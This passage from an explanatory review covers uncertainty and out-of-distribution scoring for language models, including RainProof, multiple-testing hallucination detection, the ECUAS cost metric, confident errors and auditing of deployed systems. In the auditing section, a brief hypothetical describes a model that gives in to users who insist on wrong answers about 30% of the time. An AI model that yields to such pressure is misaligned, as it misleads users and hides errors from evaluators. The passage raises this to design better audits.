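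Image classifiers show a similar mismatch. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined 21 OOD detection methods on 56 image models and found that some methods were near chance at separating correct from incorrect predictions.

Darrin and colleagues propose judging a detector by its effect on the whole system. They recommend reporting the average quality of the remaining outputs and the share removed for ordinary inputs, out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and the two combined. The detector's score should also correlate with quality in the same direction in both groups. Otherwise, a filter that removes bad translations of ordinary inputs could remove good translations of unfamiliar ones. In 2022, Ren, Luo and colleagues at Google had similarly paired OOD detection with "selective generation", a form of abstention, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language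 Models*.

RainProof's advantage is much smaller by this standard. Across all the translation tests, filtering with RainProof without a reference set raised average BLEU from 48.1 to 54.8 and removed 31.8% of inputs. Filtering by log-likelihood raised it to 55.3 and removed only 25.5%, though the researchers had fine-tuned the translation model further for this baseline, which may have helped it. They argue that likelihood is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs because its correlation with quality changes sign, from 0.25 on ordinary inputs to −0.23 on unfamiliar ones. But the sign changes only for BERTScore, one of their three quality metrics. On domain shifts, likelihood tracked quality better than RainProof did on all three.

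The proposed evaluation also covers speed and whether a person can understand the decision. RainProof takes about 0.002 seconds per input without a reference set and 0.09 seconds with one. The slower version can show a user the nearest stored example. For a Catalan sentence about working until ten at night, which the model copied instead of translating, the nearest example was "Dar gato por liebre", a Spanish idiom about swindling someone. For "Austràlia no és Àustria", which the model translated nearly correctly, the nearest example was "La vida no es fácil" ("Life is not easy"), which has a similar structure. The divergence was 1.23 for the first input and 0.82 for the second.

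### From unfamiliar inputs to hallucinations

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and hallucination detection are both ways to identify untrustworthy outputs. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) adapts an earlier statistical test for OOD inputs to LLMs. The default hypothesis is that a prompt is unlikely to cause a hallucination, and the detector checks for evidence against it.

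The method combines four existing scores, which measure in different ways how much an LLM's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. One is semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. To put the scores on a common scale, the researchers collect prompts that the model answers correctly and convert each score into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of collected prompts scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of collected prompts)

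If 19 of 1,000 collected prompts score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 20/1,001, or about 0.02. The detector then sorts the four p-values and flags the prompt if any is at or below the cutoff for its rank. For a target false alarm rate of 10%, the cutoffs are roughly 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, ignoring a small safety margin. A single p-value of 0.02 among large values is not enough to flag the prompt, but two are, because the second-smallest only has to be at or below 0.024. A prompt can therefore be flagged because one score is extreme or because several are moderately high.

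With enough collected prompts, the method guarantees with high probability that false alarms stay below the target rate, but not that it will catch any given share of hallucinations. The main experiments used 1,000 collected prompts, too few for a strong guarantee, and the researchers adjusted the cutoffs to reach a false alarm rate of 10%.

They tested four LLMs on two question-answering datasets. The combined method caught 57% to 71% of hallucination-prone prompts on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 82% to 91% on TriviaQA. It had the best AUROC in six of the eight model-dataset pairs, but the highest detection rate in only three. Its main benefit is consistency. Lexical similarity, which measures overlap in wording, was the best detector for two models on CoQA but caught only 30% on TriviaQA with Llama-2-13B, where the combined method caught 86%.

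The labelling method probably inflates these results. A prompt counts as safe only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers resemble the reference answer, so a model that is right 15 times out of 20 counts as hallucinating. Prompts with highly variable answers are therefore labelled as hallucinations almost by definition, and the four scores measure that variation. The scores would still miss confident hallucinations.

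Li, Magesh and Veeravalli's method differs from RainProof most usefully in its choice of reference prompts. RainProof stores ordinary inputs regardless of how well the model handles them, so a high score means only that an input is unusual. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli store prompts that the model answered correctly, so a high score means that the model is behaving differently from when it succeeds. This brings the test closer to what users care about, but it requires reference answers.

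OOD methods can also work on an LLM's internal features. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat the choice of each token as a classification and measure how far the model's features lie from the point where a different token would score highest. Like RainProof, their method averages over steps, and it needs only one answer. On three reasoning benchmarks with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the best version had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.76, compared with 0.63 to 0.73 for perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability. The advantage can shrink on datasets with very short answers, such as TriviaQA. Unlikely tokens were less useful here than in RainProof, and limiting the comparison to the 1,000 most likely alternatives slightly improved performance on one benchmark.

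Researchers have since reused RainProof's measures to score LLM outputs instead of screening inputs. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) includes the Rényi and Fisher–Rao scores in a software library, and *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) includes them in a study of when an LLM should look up information.

The broadest test so far is discouraging for the OOD approach. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores, including RainProof's two, on four hallucination tasks in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* Neither of RainProof's scores was among the seven best on average. Mahalanobis distance, a standard OOD method, ranked in the bottom five in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer may not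 look unusual because the same model also produces the correct answers. They tested models with only 7 to 13 billion parameters, but this explanation doesn't depend on model size.

### When the provider hides the probabilities

RainProof needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which a company that offers its model only through an online interface may not provide. Papers use different names for access to these probabilities. Darrin and colleagues call it black-box because the internal states are hidden, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli call it grey-box, and Agnimo and colleagues call it white-box.

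A partial list of probabilities may be enough at some orders but not at others. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the provider reveals only the top three probabilities, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The remaining 0.1 could all belong to one token or be spread over thousands. At order 2, the distance from uniform is between 14.32 and 14.36 bits either way. At order 0.5, which Darrin and colleagues recommend, it could be from about 3.3 to 13.8 bits. The list omits the unlikely tokens that make RainProof work better.

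If the provider reveals only the probabilities of the tokens the model chose, users can't compute the Rényi divergence, but they can still compute the likelihood of the output. This limits the loss, because likelihood did well in RainProof's filtering tests. Agnimo and colleagues also found that it is a strong baseline for LLMs and takes little compute.

When only the text is available, a detector can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Agnimo and colleagues found that scores based on contradictions between answers were useful for short factual questions and long-form writing. These scores worked less well for checking whether an answer is faithful to a supplied document or whether a model declines to answer questions about things that don't exist. Generating 20 answers also takes roughly 20 times as much computation as generating one.

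## Evaluating uncertainty scores and auditing language models

The detector RainProof recognised German medical texts well as unfamiliar inputs, but still left the translation system worse off. An uncertainty score is therefore worth adding to a deployed language model only if it leads to better decisions, and Piantanida's 2026 work deals with how to test whether it does.

### The case for a score before deployment

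Piantanida comes close to calling uncertainty estimation a condition of safe deployment. The RainProof paper, which he wrote with Darrin and Colombo, opens by describing effective control mechanisms as essential for deployed language systems and OOD detection as a key ingredient of safe behaviour. His Mila profile lists how an AI system should decide "when to defer" among his research questions. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst et al., 2026), which he co-authored, comes closest to stating the condition outright. It describes access to uncertainty as essential in high-stakes automated decisions because users need it to decide which predictions to accept. None of these texts includes the claim that an LLM must have a measure of its own uncertainty before it is deployed, so the argument for that condition is a reconstruction.

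Any LLM is sometimes wrong, and in medicine or law some of its mistakes do serious harm. Nobody can check every answer by hand, and without a score that is higher for wrong answers, people can only trust all of the answers or none. Such a score lets them decide which answers to use and which to hold back.

The argument assumes that a good enough score exists. It also doesn't show that the score has to come from the model itself, since an external checker could do the same job.

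Whether an uncertainty score is good enough depends on the penalties for errors and abstentions. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A score flags 25 answers, of which 15 are wrong, and the system abstains on those 25. If the penalty is 1 for each accepted error and 0.2 for each abstention, using every answer gives a total penalty of 20. Using the score reduces the total to 10, with 5 from the remaining errors and 5 from the abstentions. But if the penalty for each abstention is 0.7, perhaps because a specialist has to answer instead, the total with the score is 22.5, which is worse than using every answer.

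The break-even point is 0.6, because 60% of the flagged answers are wrong and accepting one gives an average loss of 0.6. In general, abstaining is better when the chance of an error is greater than the loss from abstaining. A user whose loss from abstaining is 0.7 needs to know that the flagged answers are wrong 60% of the time, not just that they are riskier than the others.

### What ECUAS measures

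Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a model's answers separately from the quality of its uncertainty scores, which they assess with AUROC or calibration error. Estienne and colleagues object that this doesn't show how well a user would do with the two together. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong and its score flags exactly those 50, giving a perfect AUROC, while another gets one question wrong and its AUROC is at chance. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for an abstention, abstaining on the first model's 50 flagged questions gives a total penalty of 10, while accepting all of the second model's answers gives a total of 1.

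A calculation like the one above combines answers and scores, but only for one abstention penalty. A developer may not know what penalty a hospital or a search engine would use, and a score that does well at a penalty of 0.2 can do badly at 0.7.

A third common metric, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), does not require setting a fixed penalty. It averages the error rate among accepted answers as the threshold varies from accepting almost nothing to accepting everything. However, AURC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if a system halved every stated chance of error.

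ECUAS, short for expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems, also covers the whole range of prices, but it takes the stated uncertainty at face value. Let u be the stated probability that an answer is wrong, and let γ be what a user pays for an abstention. The user abstains when u is greater than γ. A right answer then costs γ to every user whose γ is below u, and nothing to the others. A wrong answer costs γ to the users who abstain and 1 to those who accept it. ECUAS adds up these costs for all γ between 0 and 1, with weights proportional to γⁿ⁻¹. For LLMs, which have a huge number of possible answers, the cost of one answer works out as

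n = 0: u − e · ln u

n > 0: uⁿ⁺¹ + (n + 1)/n · (1 − uⁿ) · e

where e is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The metric is the average over all answers, so lower is better. A small n gives more weight to users who find abstentions cheap compared with errors, and Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when errors would be severe. As n grows, the metric approaches the plain error rate.

| Stated chance of error | Answer | Cost at n = 0 | Cost at n = 1 |
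|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | right | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 3% | wrong | 3.54 | 1.94 |
| 70% | right | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 70% | wrong | 1.06 | 1.09 |

A system does best under ECUAS by reporting the true chance of error. If that chance is p, the expected cost at n = 0 is u − p · ln u, which is lowest when u equals p. Statisticians call a metric with this property a proper scoring rule.

In the 100-answer example, the true error rates are 60% for the flagged answers and about 6.7% for the rest. If the system reports exactly these figures, its ECUAS at n = 0 is 0.41. If it reports 10% and 1% instead, the answers keep the same order, so AUROC and AURC don't change, but ECUAS rises to 0.61. A user who faces a penalty of 0.2 per abstention and believes the 10% figure will accept every answer, for a total penalty of 20. Abstaining on the flagged answers would have halved that total.

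ECUAS is closely related to the separate metrics. For LLMs at n = 1, the penalty is u² for a right answer and 1 + (1 − u)² for a wrong one, so the average is exactly the error rate plus the Brier score, a long-established measure of the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. The decision theory behind ECUAS gives a reason for adding the two.

It also explains why uncertainty about a text answer should concern its meaning. In the earlier Canberra example, the chance that the answer is right is the sum of the probabilities of all four phrasings, since a different wording is no worse for the user.

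Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that ECUAS may not suit users who set their threshold by trial and error and don't need a probability. Much of Piantanida's earlier work suits that kind of use. Wass-Combo and RainProof produce distances, which someone would have to convert into probabilities of error before evaluating them with ECUAS.

### Results on LLMs

The researchers tested seven LLMs, from the small Qwen3.5 4B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning modes off where possible. None of them is a leading model now. The researchers obtained confidence scores in three ways: multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, asking the model whether its answer was true and taking the probability of "True", and asking the model to give a confidence score along with its answer. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 455 questions from TriviaQA.

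| Source of confidence | Error rate | AUROC | AURC | ECUAS, n = 0 | ECUAS, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 11.9% | 0.891 | 0.025 | 0.272 | 0.182 |
| Probability of "True" | 11.9% | 0.881 | 0.026 | 0.573 | 0.205 |
| Stated number | 10.8% | 0.853 | 0.024 | 0.462 | 0.188 |

The three methods have almost equal AURC, but their cost at n = 0 differs by a factor of two. The method with the fewest errors does not give the most useful confidence estimates.

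No method was reliable everywhere. Asking whether the answer was true worked well for most models on TriviaQA, but its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.55 for all seven on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Stated confidence also did badly on MMLU. A system that always reported complete uncertainty would have an ECUAS of 1. At n = 0, five of the seven models did worse than that, with Qwen3.5 4B at 2.05. The cause is wrong answers with stated confidence close to 100%, since −ln u grows without limit as u approaches 0. The n = 0 results may therefore depend heavily on how the software handles a stated confidence of exactly 100%.

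The grading method also affects the results. The researchers reviewed the TriviaQA answers by hand unless every system's answer matched a reference, because automatic grading was often wrong. Ministral 3 8B's error rate was 36.9% when an LLM judge labelled the answers and 23.7% with human labels. For Gemini 2.5 Pro at n = 0, token probabilities were the best method under the judge's labels, but the stated number was best under the human labels. That model made only about 20 errors, so changing a few labels can reverse the order.

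### Confident errors

The argument for deployment is weaker if scores miss the most harmful errors. In the ICML paper *Position* (2026), Chen, Da and colleagues argue that most uncertainty methods for LLMs are forms of clustering. Semantic entropy clusters answers explicitly, while other methods build a graph of similar answers to estimate how many distinct meanings there are. These methods measure consistency rather than truth, so if a model keeps repeating the same false answer, the answers form one tight cluster and the uncertainty score is low.

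Chen and colleagues also say that asking a model whether its answer is true is a form of clustering. This is less convincing, because the method doesn't compare several answers and their main evidence is a plot in which the model's internal states separate into high-confidence and low-confidence groups.

They also show that the methods disagree. On a set of science questions, they compared the 10% that each method rated most uncertain for Qwen2.5-32B. Semantic entropy and the probability of "True" shared about 15% of each list, when chance alone would give 10%. The closest pair of methods shared about 37%. This is good evidence that the scores don't all measure the same quantity, though it doesn't show how many confident hallucinations each one misses.

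The results from Estienne and colleagues show a more worrying pattern. The table gives each Gemini model's error rate and the AUROC of its token probabilities.

| Model | TriviaQA errors | TriviaQA AUROC | MMLU errors | MMLU AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.9% | 0.891 | 18.1% | 0.816 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.4% | 0.855 | 14.5% | 0.726 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.4% | 0.729 | 8.7% | 0.622 |

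The more accurate the model, the harder it was to detect its remaining errors. Perhaps better models mostly avoid the errors they would have made with low confidence. Three models from one family are too few to establish this, and on MMLU the AUROC of the stated numbers rose slightly with accuracy, from 0.624 to 0.669.

One defence of existing scores is that they are meant to measure a model's belief, so high uncertainty about a firmly held false belief would be a mistake. Chen and colleagues accept that belief differs from correctness, but reply that a safeguard has to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is also what researchers test when they report AUROC. Their reply seems right for deployment.

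A better reply is that a score can miss confident errors and still be worth having. The score in the cost example missed five errors and still halved the total cost. But if those five were the dangerous ones and cost 10 each, the score would reduce the total only from 65 to 55. The score could even increase the harm if people checked unflagged answers less carefully because of it.

Chen and colleagues want researchers to report the share of errors a score catches when it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. This would expose a score that does well only on easy cases, but it needs far more data than most studies have. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 435 right answers on TriviaQA, so a single false alarm would exceed the limit. ECUAS at n = 0 penalises confident errors heavily and works with smaller samples, but it is an average, so one wrong answer with a stated error chance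 of 0.1% adds only about 0.007 to the score over 1,000 answers.

They also recommend testing scores through conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to build sets of possible answers that contain a correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If a score gives false answers high confidence, the sets must be larger to reach that rate.

The clustering critique mostly doesn't apply to Piantanida's own detectors. Chen and colleagues exempt methods based on token probabilities, and RainProof is one of these. They favour supervised methods, which learn from labelled mistakes, and Rel-U is one of those. The exemption doesn't help RainProof much, because token probabilities can be as high for a confident hallucination as for a correct answer.

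### Questions with several right answers

Scores can also fail in the opposite way, by indicating doubt when a question has several correct answers. Suppose someone asks an LLM to name a planet with rings, and it divides its probability equally among Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. All four are right, but DOCTOR's ratio would be as high as in the Canberra example. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, because the four answers have different meanings.

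Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested this problem with two datasets of ambiguous questions. For each question, they estimated the true distribution of answers from how often facts occur together. Scores that worked well on unambiguous questions fell to nearly chance level, whether they were based on the model's output probabilities, its internal representations or disagreement among several models. The researchers also explain theoretically why output probabilities and groups of models are fundamentally limited here. Intuitively, any spread in the probabilities signals ignorance when only one answer is right, but the same spread may be what a well-informed model should produce when several are right.

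The effect probably depends on the kind of ambiguity. *MAQA* (2024), which presents a dataset of questions with multiple answers, reports that AUROC fell much more on its own world-knowledge questions than on AmbigQA, an older set of ambiguous questions. Its explanation is that most AmbigQA questions still call for a single answer. A deployer could therefore use a score only for tasks with one right answer, such as looking up a dose, and have the system ask for clarification when a question is vague.

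For other tasks, the relevant quantity is the probability that the particular answer is acceptable, however many alternatives there are. Asking the model whether its answer is true is a direct way to estimate this probability, but the MMLU results show that this method can be unreliable.

### Auditing the whole system

Both problems are hard to see from the score alone, so someone has to audit the system from outside. *Auditing Is Not Evaluating*, a position paper that Mila lists among Piantanida's publications, argues that standard evaluation tools can mislead auditors who simply reuse them. For example, a model may look robust because it was tested on static prompts, while real users adapt to its replies.

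Suppose a model answers 99% of questions correctly but gives in 30% of the time when a user insists on a wrong answer. A test made up of single questions would show a 1% error rate. If half of users pushed back, about one conversation in six would end with a wrong answer.

*Source-Free Class Relearning*, another paper in Piantanida's Mila list, gives a real example from image classification. Developers sometimes want a network to forget a class of images. A static test may suggest that this has worked because the network no longer recognises the class, but the network may still contain enough information for an auditor to restore it by updating the final layer, without any of the original images.

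*Auditing Is Not Evaluating* calls for dynamic, contextual, budget-aware and reliable evidence. Its framework has four components: the audit's scope, an interactor, an evaluator and an output. The paper uses a hypothetical hospital chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines to show how these components could work together.

The scope would specify the risk, such as wrong doses, and the system that patients actually use, including any search tools, the abstention threshold and the pharmacist who receives the withheld questions. This makes the evidence contextual. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, similarly argue that testing a model's responses to fixed inputs can't support claims about a deployed system. The arrangement of a system's parts can also matter. In *Corrupting Ties*,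 also on Piantanida's list, researchers replaced some agents' responses with biased ones in networks of LLMs. The biased responses had the greatest effect when the agents worked in sequence, and in star-shaped networks they had a larger effect when the biased agent was at the centre.

The interactor, which could be a person or another program, would conduct the conversations. To produce dynamic evidence, it has to choose each message based on the last reply, for instance by repeating a question with a false assumption added. Such conversations take time and money, so the budget limits what an audit can establish. If 300 randomly chosen conversations contain no wrong dose, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. With 10,000 conversations a month, that still allows for up to about 100 wrong doses a month.

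The evaluator would decide which replies are wrong, and its mistakes carry over into the result. An LLM judge as inaccurate as the one that graded Ministral's trivia answers could make a safe chatbot look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe. The output would include the finding, its margin of error, and the conditions under which it holds.

Some audits alter benchmark questions to check whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) warn that the method of such an audit can create the result it reports, without any sign that this has happened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer as rigorous verification by a third party with secure access to non-public information, so a developer's own uncertainty score wouldn't qualify, however good it was.

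An audit is especially useful for finding the errors that a score misses. In the 100-answer example, a reviewer who checks only the 25 flagged answers finds 15 errors and learns nothing about the other five. Checking 25 randomly chosen unflagged answers would find between one and two of these confident errors on average. The auditor could then estimate how often they occur and whether the threshold suits the hospital's costs. But an error rate from last month's audit won't show whether the answer to a new patient's question about a dose is wrong, so the hospital still needs a score or a person to check that answer.
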